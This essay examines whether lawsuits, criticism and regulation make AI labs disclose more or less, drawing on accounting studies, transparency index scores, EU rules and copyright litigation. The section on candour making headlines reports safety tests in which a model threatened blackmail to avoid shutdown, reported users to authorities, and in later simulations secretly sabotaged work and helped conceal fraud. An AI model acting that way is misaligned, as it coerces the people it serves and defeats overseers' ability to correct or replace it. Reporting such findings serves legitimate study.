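Companies disclosed less after legal pressure on them fell, according to a study by Houston, Lin and colleagues described in the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states made shareholder class actions harder to bring, and the number of suits fell much more there than elsewhere. The study matched 467 companies in those states with similar ones elsewhere. The two groups had issued about the same number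 of forecasts before the ruling, but three years later the western companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. When the Supreme Court made the rules more uniform in 2007, the western companies became more likely to issue forecasts again.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, studied derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board's permission first, which boards usually refuse. The number of these suits fell by about a third. With less legal pressure, companies reported more good news and more bad news, issued more forecasts, made more voluntary filings and wrote longer discussions of their results.

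The increase was larger at companies in unpredictable businesses, where an honest forecast is more likely to turn out wrong and look misleading later. This suggests a way to reconcile the studies. Companies may issue more warnings when lawsuits accuse them of keeping quiet, but avoid specific statements when lawsuits use their own words against them. A failure-to-warn suit against a lab could have both effects, because it punishes silence but the plaintiff may prove the claim with the lab's own research.

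Legal risk may also affect what a company publishes. According to a LexBlog summary of a study by Robinson, Skinner and Wang, companies seemed to think that publishing their past emissions carried a high risk of lawsuits and that publishing targets carried a low one. Labs with similar worries would publish policies and goals more readily than test results. Lower legal risk doesn't guarantee more information, though. The Fashion Law's *Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Companies' ESG Reporting?* describes a study in which companies that expected lower litigation costs adopted a more optimistic tone but did not publish more reports on their environmental and social record.

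Companies can also respond to lawsuits by changing their wording. In February 2026, lawyers told Bloomberg Law that public companies were making more cautious claims about what AI could do for them, as investors sued over unmet promises. One lawyer who represents investors thought companies had probably been writing broader warnings too. Less hype is useful to investors, but a broad warning may tell them little. *The effect of securities litigation risk on firm value and disclosure* (Donelson, Hutzler and colleagues, 2024) examined the risk descriptions that companies must publish by law, around a Supreme Court case involving Goldman Sachs. The descriptions became shorter and used more uncertain and weak terms, but they became less like those of other companies in the same industry, which may mean they contained less boilerplate.

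These studies show how legal risk affects managers' disclosure of what they already know. They can't test whether lawsuits stop research, because a public company has to calculate its earnings and its managers can't avoid knowing them. The evidence on whether companies choose to study a risk or ignore it is mostly theory and the history of untested chemicals.

### When candour makes headlines

A lab can suffer bad publicity for what it discloses, even without a lawsuit. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with a 120-page system card. In one test, the company placed the model in a fictional firm and gave it access to emails indicating that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer shut it down. Anthropic had designed the scenario to make the model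 choose between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone. In another test, the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct.

Headlines reported that Anthropic's model "resorted to blackmail". Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reported that critics on social media also attacked Anthropic over the whistleblowing result, and that some said it would make users distrust the model and the company. Goldman thought Anthropic had been right to publish, but feared that the backlash would lead other labs to reveal less about their own models. A lab could have avoided the headlines by not running such a test or by keeping the results to itself.

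There is little direct evidence that the backlash made labs publish less. Goldman noted that Google had published a safety report late and that OpenAI had released a model without one, but those cases were in March and April, before the blackmail story. Labs don't announce the results they decide not to publish, so outsiders could easily miss a real effect.

Anthropic kept publishing alarming results. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a post on the company's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) refer back to the blackmail research and describe new simulations in which AI models secretly sabotaged work and helped a user conceal fraud. They tested models from six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the results did not reflect badly on Anthropic alone. But Anthropic presents itself as a company that takes safety seriously and can gain from publishing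 such work, so its example is weak evidence about labs that sell themselves on other grounds.

The shareholder research suggests that publicity can also lead companies to disclose more. Billings and colleagues found that the increase in early warnings was concentrated among companies whose lawsuits brought the largest rises in media coverage. But those companies were in the news for warning too little or too late, and Anthropic for something it had chosen to reveal.

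## The case that competition and security matter more

Some observers doubt that lawsuits, critics and regulators have much influence on what labs publish. In their view, a lab withholds information mainly because rivals could copy its methods, or because criminals and hostile governments could misuse them. Those reasons would remain without lawsuits, criticism or regulation, so on this view outside pressure only changes decisions that were already close.

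The standard example is Google, whose researchers published the Transformer in 2017. OpenAI then used this AI model design to build its GPT series. In 2025, a current Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now", according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

### When publishing gives something away

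The unravelling argument, in which silence exposes a weak lab, assumes that disclosure is free. The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia dropped that assumption in a 1983 model, in which a manager can reveal or withhold information about a firm's value, but revealing it costs the firm a fixed amount, for instance because competitors learn something useful. The manager therefore reveals only news that is good enough to be worth the cost, and the higher the cost, the better the news has to be (Richarson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

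Suppose again that three labs scored 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test, and that to publish a credible result a lab has to explain how it trained and tested its model, which gives rivals know-how worth 20 points. If all three stay silent, readers assume each scored the average, 60. The lab that scored 90 ends up with 70 if it publishes, so it does. Readers then assume 45 for each of the others. The lab that scored 60 would end up with only 40 by publishing, so it stays silent, and the lab that scored 30 does too.

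A lab's silence is now harder to interpret. A lab with a poor result can give the same commercial reason for keeping it private as a lab with a decent one, so readers can't tell which kind of result a silent lab has.

The model also shows when pressure would work. Suppose critics or regulators make silence cost a lab 6 points.

| Value of the know-how given away | Who publishes without pressure | Who publishes if silence costs 6 |
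|---|---|---|
| 10 | Labs scoring 90 and 60 | Labs scoring 90 and 60 |
| 20 | Lab scoring 90 | Labs scoring 90 and 60 |
| 50 | None | None |

When the know-how is worth 20, the lab that scored 60 gets 40 for publishing and 39 for silence, so it publishes. When the know-how is worth 50, even the best lab gets 40 for publishing and 54 for silence, so it stays silent unless the penalty for silence exceeds 20 points. When the know-how is worth 10, the pressure makes no difference because the same labs would publish without it.

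Zhu notes in lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper that commercially sensitive information may become less sensitive over time, which could explain why firms release some news late. If the know-how in the example were worth 20 today and 10 in six months, the lab that scored 60 would wait six months to publish.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size or architecture, the hardware and computing power used, the training data or the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. To show that it could predict a large model's performance from small ones, OpenAI plotted the models' errors against the computing power used to train them, but it rescaled the axis so that GPT-4's computing power equals one. Readers can therefore see how quickly errors fell, but not how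 much computing power GPT-4 took.

OpenAI did not withhold everything. The same document included a long system card on risks such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the spread of weapons.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in interviews that competition was a bigger reason than safety for the company's secrecy. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reported that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason", though it would become one (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). In a clip that Stanford published in April 2023, an interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because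 it needed money from investors such as Microsoft. Sutskever answered that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the driver and that the field was "in the competitive phase" (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023).

Sutskever put safety second each time, though it would have been the more flattering explanation, so the competitive motive is easy to believe. The interviews are much weaker evidence about legal motives. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators over training data, and some people suspected that OpenAI was hiding its data for fear of similar suits. When Vincent asked about this, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the model's size. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. An executive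 who feared a copyright suit would have good reason not to tell a reporter, because a plaintiff could quote the answer in court.

The interviews are also old. Sutskever expected that within a few years models would be powerful enough for safety to justify secrecy. Models have become far more capable since 2023, so security may well influence labs' decisions more now.

### The wait at Google DeepMind

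Google DeepMind adopted its six-month embargo and extra approvals to keep a competitive edge, according to a Financial Times report cited in Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). A former DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that the company now "cares more about product" than about publishing results for the public good.

The length of the embargo is evidence of a competitive motive, because a lab that mainly feared lawsuits or misuse would have little reason to choose a short delay. A new training method is less useful to a rival after six months, since the rival may have found it independently or moved on to something better. But a list of pirated books is about as useful to a plaintiff after six months as before, and instructions that could help someone build a weapon remain dangerous.

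Other papers seem to have been held back for different reasons. Researchers said that DeepMind withheld work showing that Google's own models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Neither kind of paper necessarily reveals anything a rival could copy. Hiding poor results for Google's models protects sales, which is also a competitive motive, though bad publicity would make the damage worse. Competition is a poor explanation for holding back a paper about OpenAI's faults, since publishing it should help Google. Managers may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

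### Safety research that stays inside

Labs may share safety research more freely than other work. Anthropic said it was committed to publishing all of its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024).

Staff accounts are more mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. The same year, an AI safety researcher gathered accounts from current and former staff at the leading labs. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that publishing required a growing number of approvals and that it was much harder to publish a policy problem without a solution. Another former OpenAI employee said the company's since-disbanded Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI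 systems more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. A senior Anthropic researcher said staff were "generally very free to publish" but weighed the value of a paper against the effort of writing it.

The researcher who collected these accounts was confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less sure why. The conversations were few and informal, and some may be out of date. Most of this research probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time or results too minor for a paper. The demand for a solution seems to come more from concern about reputation than from fear of rivals, because a policy paper gives competitors little they can use.

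Safety findings can have commercial value. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. An AI lab that sells reliability to businesses could be reluctant to publish safety findings for the same reason.

Withholding papers protects a lab only partly, because researchers talk to each other and change employers. One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. Noam Shazeer, whose research at Google underpinned the generative AI boom, joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Information. If rivals learn most of a lab's methods anyway, publishing them harms its competitive position less than its managers may think.

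### Fewer papers, fewer details

The best count of labs' papers comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they counted 969 papers from Google DeepMind, 369 from Microsoft, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. They found some evidence of a broad decline in publishing between 2023 and 2024, particularly steep at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons, and that it has changed from a pure research lab into the home of Google's Gemini models.

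The drop came before the Financial Times reported the embargo, so the new rules may explain little of it. The count also leaves out system cards, so a lab that wrote fewer papers but longer system cards would appear to be disclosing less.

Newer companies publish very little. The blog Roughly Daily quotes an article in *Science* about a July 2026 analysis of AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never played a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint, and together they produced one in every thousand AI papers published in 2025. Most of these startups probably attract far less attention from critics and regulators than OpenAI, so pressure probably doesn't explain why they publish so little.

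What papers contain can also change without their number falling. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti in 2024 that big technology companies were still publishing many papers but were less likely to reveal how their most advanced models worked. Meanwhile OpenAI kept writing about safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analysed 424 web articles and 180 publications by the company from 2015 to 2025. In the web articles, the words "safety" and "risk" became much more common after 2022 and peaked in 2024. Word counts don't measure how much readers learned, but OpenAI clearly did not respond to competition by going silent on every subject.

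AI labs now publish few technical details about their models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had open-source training code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of several of their largest models, the amount of training data and the length of training. Developers of leading American models no longer directly report the computing power used to train them, so outsiders estimate it from hardware and usage.

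Wan and colleagues found that only two of the 13 companies they rated in 2025, IBM and Writer, disclosed the computing power used in their model's final training run. AI21 Labs, another of the 13, published its figure in 2024, along with its energy use and carbon emissions, but withheld all three for its 2025 model. This fits the idea that pressure has a limited effect on disclosure. Companies released new figures on computing power in 2024 after the index requested reports, but at least one later stopped.

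### Silence with more than one cause

Fear of rivals and fear of copyright suits would both lead a lab to keep quiet about its training data, so withholding that information doesn't show which fear is responsible. Whether a lab discloses its computing power is a better test, because the number of chips in a data centre is useful to a competitor but of little use to a novelist suing over pirated books. OpenAI withheld both kinds of information in 2023, so competition alone is enough to explain the secrecy, though legal risk may have added to it. The test is imperfect, because environmental critics could also use figures on computing power to estimate a model's carbon emissions.

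Strauss and colleagues say both litigation risk and competitive pressure make labs reluctant to share records of how people use their products. Competition for know-how does not explain one pattern in their paper counts well. The universities published about 2.3 times as many papers on generative AI as the companies, but more than six times as many on misinformation and almost six times as many that mention medical settings. A finding that a chatbot misleads patients gives competitors little to copy, but it could help a plaintiff or a journalist. Academics may also be more interested in these subjects.

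Wan and colleagues attribute companies' disclosure more to their own priorities than to any industry-wide pressure. This also weakens a simple competitive explanation, because every company in the index has rivals. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, had the three highest scores. Their customers may want documentation, in which case competition would push these companies to disclose more. These companies may also face fewer lawsuits and less criticism than the makers of popular chatbots.

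### Predictions that could separate the views

If competition and security matter most, a lab would withhold roughly the same information whether or not anyone is suing it. If pressure makes labs publish less, the deepest cuts would be at the companies facing lawsuits and in the findings most useful to plaintiffs. If pressure makes labs publish more, they would make lasting increases in what they publish on the subjects that critics and regulators target, including subjects useful to rivals.

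The competitive explanation also predicts that a lab will publish less as it gains something worth copying, while labs that are behind have less to lose by sharing. In early 2024 Albergotti described Meta as the only leading company that still published its research and released its models. Meta's later retreat is harder to interpret, because its transparency score dropped even though it was falling behind.

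Confidential disclosure may be the most useful test of whether labs withhold details because of competition or legal risk. A lab that fears only its rivals should be willing to show sensitive details to an auditor who promises secrecy, but a lab that fears lawsuits has more reason to refuse, because a plaintiff may be able to obtain the auditor's report in discovery. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to give technical details of GPT-4 to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. By October 2026, when Reuters reported on the labs' negotiations with outside evaluators, the dispute was over what the evaluators could publish. Giving evaluators access but restricting what they publish fits the competitive explanation, though a lab worried about headlines would want the same restriction.

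## How to tell whether pressure caused a change

Suppose a critic complains that a lab released a model without a safety report, and ten days later the lab publishes one. The complaint may have caused the publication. But if the lab had always planned to publish that report on that day, the complaint had no effect on it. If the lab had planned to publish a shorter report three months later, the complaint led to an earlier and longer one. The effect of pressure is the difference between what a lab published and what it would have published without the pressure. Researchers call the second of these the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so outsiders have to estimate it.

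Success stories are weak evidence that complaints work, because labs may have published the missing reports anyway. If labs publish 40% of missing reports within a month whether or not anyone complains, critics who write to them about 50 missing reports will see about 20 appear within a month. The critics could truthfully say that these reports followed their letters, even though the letters had no effect. Measuring the effect of complaints requires knowing how often labs publish missing reports that nobody complained about.

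Pressures can also cancel out. A disclosure law might lead a lab to publish some facts about its training data while copyright suits lead it to withhold others, and an outsider who saw no overall change could wrongly conclude that neither had an effect. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a conflict of this kind, in which developers may rationally break a disclosure rule because the penalties are milder than those they could face under copyright or privacy law for what they revealed.

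The main kinds of evidence that pressure caused a change are, from strongest to weakest, internal documents, a lab's public explanation, comparisons between labs that a rule covers and labs that it doesn't, comparisons of document versions, the delay between a model's release and its safety report, and index scores. Internal documents and public explanations can give the reason for a decision, while the rest show only what changed and when. The order is rough, since a vague press statement is weaker evidence than a careful comparison of many companies.

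### Internal documents

The best evidence is an email or draft written while the decision was still open, especially if it records both the original plan and the reason for dropping it. If a manager writes on Monday that a paper will come out on Friday, and on Wednesday that its data section must be cut because of a lawsuit, an outsider can see almost directly what the lab would have published without the lawsuit. An earlier schedule that already left out the data section, or evidence that the manager had no say in the decision, would weaken the claim that the lawsuit caused the cut.

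Outsiders see companies' internal documents only through leaks and court cases, such as the copyright suit that made some of Meta's internal messages public. These documents are not a fair sample, because lawyers request what is relevant to their claim and attach the most damaging items to their filings, and companies that aren't sued don't hand over any.

Attorney-client privilege probably biases the sample further. A manager who holds back a paper because a rival might copy it can say so in an ordinary email, which could come out in discovery. If the reason is a lawyer's advice, it may appear only in a privileged message. The documents that become public therefore tend to understate legal motives and overstate commercial ones. Staff can also learn to keep sensitive reasons out of writing, as Google's coaching on forbidden words showed. So the absence of lawsuits from a set of emails is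 weak evidence that lawsuits didn't matter.

### A lab's public explanation

A lab's own explanation is more convincing when it is specific and when the lab would have preferred to give a different one. Ilya Sutskever's remark that competition mattered more than safety was convincing for this reason. Labs sometimes also volunteer their reasons for disclosing something, as Anthropic did for its 2026 review of its models' conduct. An announcement made before the pressure began helps rule out pressure as the cause, because it shows that the lab already planned to publish.

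Labs usually prefer to present disclosures as their own idea and secrecy as prudence. Wan and colleagues recorded how companies explained gaps in their disclosures for the 2025 transparency index. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 questions, saying in effect that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage, so readers learn little about why it withheld any particular item. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information on 33 questions. Google gave more specific reasons, for instance that details of its training data could help someone poison the data, or that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods.

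Wan and colleagues do not include fear of lawsuits among the reasons they list for Google, although they believe that copyright litigation discourages companies from describing their training data. Like Sutskever's answers about training data, this omission is weak evidence of whether legal pressure had an effect.

Outsiders can also check a company's explanation against what it and other companies do. Google and Anthropic both cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both disclose enough about how they guard their models' weights against theft to earn the index's point for it. Security concerns therefore don't rule out disclosure, even about security itself. Another company declined to take part in the 2025 index, saying this type of transparency is not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, yet the three top scorers all sell to businesses.

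### Labs that a rule covers and labs that it doesn't

Suppose labs subject to a new law go from disclosing 40 facts to 55, while other labs go from 40 to 50. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, the law added five facts (15 minus 10). Researchers call this method difference-in-differences. The studies of shareholder lawsuits similarly compared companies in states where suing became harder with companies elsewhere.

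The comparison is convincing if the two groups followed the same trend for years and diverged only when the rule took effect. If they diverged earlier, something else probably caused it.

Frontier labs that face a rule are hard to compare with labs that don't, because there are few labs and most face the same rules. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, so the labs it doesn't cover are likely to differ from the others in many ways. A lab that writes a document for European readers will often put it online for everyone, so a comparison between countries could make an effective rule look useless.

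Dates can partly make up for the lack of a comparison group. The EU's duty to publish a summary of a model's training data began on August 2, 2025, but penalties became possible only a year later. In December 2025 the think tank Open Future wrote in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that it had seen no meaningful summaries for recent models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries as of August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began. The same group's *GPAI Training Transparency* page now lists 80.

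The timing suggests that the risk of a fine did more to prompt publication than the duty to publish. The evidence is imperfect, because Open Future looked at a few prominent models while the Lab searched widely, and more searching turns up more summaries. Models that do not face enforcement until 2027 could serve as the missing comparison group. If their developers have published summaries just as often, the 2026 deadline is a poor explanation. Someone also has to read the summaries, because a count treats a vague one the same as a detailed one. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out to grade them in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

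A rule can also require what companies already do. According to the text of SB 53, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice". Counting the big labs' frameworks before and after the law took effect would therefore show little about its effect. Any effect is more likely to appear among developers that had no framework, or in what the frameworks contain.

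### Comparing versions of a document

Archived copies let outsiders compare the old and new versions of a safety framework sentence by sentence. In *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu (2026) did this for twelve revisions by seven developers. Zhu matched each commitment in the old version with its counterpart in the new one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or removed it. Of 306 commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

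Zhu also checked whether a reader could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. Eight revisions came with an account, and 64% of their material changes could not be properly identified from it. The share was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings. On a looser standard, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, 30% of material changes could not be identified. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a danger threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of speed as an example. It removed the number from the revised threshold, but said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

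In July 2026, evaluators for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, similarly found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, and gave no company more than a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

Comparing versions of a document shows what changed but seldom why, though the wording occasionally indicates the cause. In its separate compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish its justification for a material change within 30 days. Zhu found that this passage follows SB 53 almost word for word, which is hard to explain without the law. Wan and colleagues noticed that Google had added harmful manipulation to its framework, a risk that the EU Code of Practice lists. Google might have added it anyway, but the match makes the Code a plausible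 cause.

Without such a match, an outsider has only the dates. Zhu split the revisions at January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect. In their accounts of the revisions, developers did not identify 60% of the changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. The share of changes that weakened commitments fell from 78% to 72%. These figures show no sign that the law made developers more candid about revisions or drove them to weaken their promises faster. Zhu considered the groups too small to support any causal claim.

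The method depends on complete archives. Developers replaced nine files with altered text under the same address or version label, and two of those changes were material. Someone who compared only the numbered versions would have missed them. The method also depends on judgement about what counts as a material change. Zhu used language models to help classify the commitments, and no second person independently checked the results. Classifications by other models agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a developer had announced them. The finding that most changes were weakenings held for every coder.

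### Days between a model and its safety report

The number of days between a model's release and its safety report is easy to calculate and explain to the public. If this gap shortens after a burst of criticism, and shortens more at the labs that critics singled out, that supports the claim that pressure caused the change.

The release date is often ambiguous. If a lab opens a preview on March 1, puts the finished model on sale on May 1 and publishes its report on May 10, the report is 70 days late counting from the preview or nine days late counting from the sale date. Google announced that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would follow once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Critics could count from the first day the public used the model,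 while Google could count from the later date of general availability.

A lab's existing plans also make it hard to tell whether pressure caused a change. On April 2, 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but a week later the company had still not published a model card (Fortune, 2025). If a report appears after such a promise, we need evidence that critics changed its date or contents to credit them for it.

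The average delay between a model's release and its report can also rise when pressure works. If three models' reports appear after 0, 10 and 20 days and a fourth model's report never appears, the average delay of the published reports is 10 days. If critics then persuade the fourth model's lab to publish on day 170, the average rises to 50 days, even though the public knows more. A lab can also reduce its delay to zero by rushing out a thin report on release day, so the figure means little unless someone reads the reports.

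### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Index scores are the broadest evidence and the hardest to connect to a cause. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about how they build their flagship models, what they reveal about the models' abilities and risks, and how people use the models. A company earns one point for each question on which it discloses enough. Two researchers score each company separately and then settle their disagreements, which affected 138 of 1,300 judgements in 2025. The company then receives a draft and can object or disclose more. This raised the average 2025 score by almost ten points, so a score partly reflects how much work a company's staff put into answering.

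| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Companies agreeing to file a report | Not asked | 14 of 19 (74%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

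The index is also a form of pressure. When the first edition came out, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, hoped the scores would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. This pressure may have contributed to the 21-point rise the next year, though the new requests for reports probably account for some of it.

Roughly two thirds of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. They scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and these four averaged only about 22. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49 in 2025, about six points lower than before. The stricter and newer questions may account for some of those six points.

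Six companies did not file reports for the index in 2025, so the researchers wrote the reports from public sources. Those six scored about half as much on average as the seven that filed, because a company can reveal things in its own report that no outsider could find. Companies that decline to file may also be more secretive, since they averaged 3.5 points on six questions about things that are public by nature, such as a model's code or terms of use, while the companies that filed averaged 4.6. The share of companies agreeing to file fell from 74% to 30%, but this may not mean that the index was losing influence, because the researchers had also contacted new companies, and seven of the nine companies in both editions filed again.

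Mistral, Meta and OpenAI had the largest falls, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes.

- Mistral fell from 55 to 18. In 2024 the researchers scored an open model on the basis of Mistral's own report. In 2025 they scored a closed model and wrote the report themselves, so a large part of the 37-point fall may reflect these differences.
- Meta's fall from 60 to 31 can't come from a change of reporter, because it filed its own report both times. It had described the categories of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2, but made no similar disclosure for Llama 4.
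- OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, also with its own report both times. In 2024 it named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and in 2025 it named none. The system card for its o3 model also contained much less than GPT-4's on how the company enforces its usage rules.

Specific disappearances like these are better evidence than total scores because a reader can see exactly which information has gone, but they don't show why the company withdrew it. Among the six companies the researchers have scored every time, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two in 2025. By then both faced more lawsuits and stronger competition, and either could have contributed.

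The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. In October 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame reported that edition's results as current in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). A journal published Wan and colleagues' paper in 2026, so citations of it dated 2026 refer to the 2025 scores.

Wan and colleagues predicted that training data disclosure would improve in the next edition because of the EU's summary rule, and they had written their questions to match the EU's template. A prediction is harder to adjust to fit the results than an explanation given afterwards. If scores for training data rise and the rest stay flat, the law will be a good candidate for the cause. If all the scores rise together, a general change at the companies would explain the rise equally well.

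### A worked example: signing the EU Code

Comparing how index scores changed for companies that signed the EU Code of Practice and companies that didn't may help show whether signing made companies more open. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed part of it. All seven full signatories were also in the 2024 edition, as were two companies that had not signed, AI21 Labs and Meta.

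| Company | 2025 score | Change since 2024 | Signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Yes |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | −9 | No |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | No |

Stanford CRFM says only that AI21 Labs lost less than ten points, so the table uses nine. The seven signatories lost 17 points in total, an average of 2.4, and the two non-signatories lost 38, an average of 19. The signatories' average loss was therefore 16.6 points smaller. If AI21 Labs lost less than nine points, the gap would be smaller, but still at least 12.6.

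The Code probably had little effect on this result. The seven companies that filed reports prepared them in May and June 2025, and the Code came out midway through the project. The companies could still add disclosures in August and September, after the EU's rules had taken effect, but Wan and colleagues believe the Code did not affect the amount of transparency they measured.

The companies also chose whether to sign. IBM advertises its openness to business customers, and a company like that is likely both to sign the Code and to raise its score. Excluding IBM and Writer, the signatories lost 12.8 points on average and the gap shrank to 6.2. The researchers had also changed most of the questions, so a company's score could change even if what it published did not. Bommasani helped write both the Code and the index, and some of the new questions match the EU's template, which may have favoured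 companies that were already preparing for EU rules. The researchers wrote the 2025 reports on two signatories, Anthropic and Mistral, which may have put signatories at a disadvantage.

The gap could also be due to chance, which a permutation test can assess. The test assumes that signing made no difference, so each company's score would have changed by the same amount whether or not it signed. The two non-signatories could then have been any of the 36 possible pairs among the nine companies. The p-value is the share of those pairs that would produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

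Eight of the 36 pairs have a gap at least as large as the real pair's, so the p-value is 8/36, or 0.22. The eight are the real pair, Meta with OpenAI, and Mistral with each of the other six companies that lost points. A smaller loss at AI21 Labs would raise the count to as many as 11. A gap this large would therefore arise by chance in at least a fifth of cases, far more often than the one in twenty that researchers usually accept.

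With so few companies, no result could have been much more convincing. The lowest possible p-value is 1/36 (about 0.028), and only if the non-signatories had been Meta and Mistral, the two companies with the biggest losses. The next lowest is 2/36 (about 0.056), which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Zhu had the same problem when comparing eight framework revisions by the type of account that came with them. Those revisions can be grouped in only 56 ways, and a difference of eight points gave a p-value of 0.13.

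Comparing more companies would help rule out chance, but the companies would still have chosen whether to sign. Wan and colleagues compared the 2025 scores of all 13 companies, counting xAI as a signatory, and the eight signatories averaged 11.2 points more than the other five. There are 1,287 ways to pick five companies out of 13, so a very small p-value is possible in principle. Even then, the test would show only that signatories differ from non-signatories, which could easily be because open companies are more willing to sign.

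## Copyright lawsuits and disclosure of training data

When a lab names the books or websites it copied to train a model, the copyright owners learn whom to sue. Copyright suits are therefore a good test of whether legal pressure makes labs publish less. They also concern one kind of information, began on known dates, and have made some of the labs' internal messages public through discovery.

Most of the suits depend on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, based mainly on the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original. Labs argue that training is fair use because a model learns patterns of language and doesn't reproduce the works. Authors and publishers answer that the labs took their work without paying and built products that compete with it. Many also object to how the labs got the books, in several cases from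 pirate libraries.

### What Meta stopped naming

In February 2023 Meta's researchers published a paper on LLaMA, the company's first widely used large language model. They listed each source of training data and its share of the total. Books made up 4.5% and came from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site.

Authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman sued Meta on July 7, 2023, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*. They relied on the LLaMA paper and traced the Books3 dataset to a pirate site. Their lawyers also used Meta's papers to decide what to request in discovery. They asked for documents about the Gutenberg collection mentioned in the LLaMA paper, and Meta called the request overbroad but agreed to search for the dataset. They also asked the court to make Meta hand over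 data described in particular sections of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 351*.

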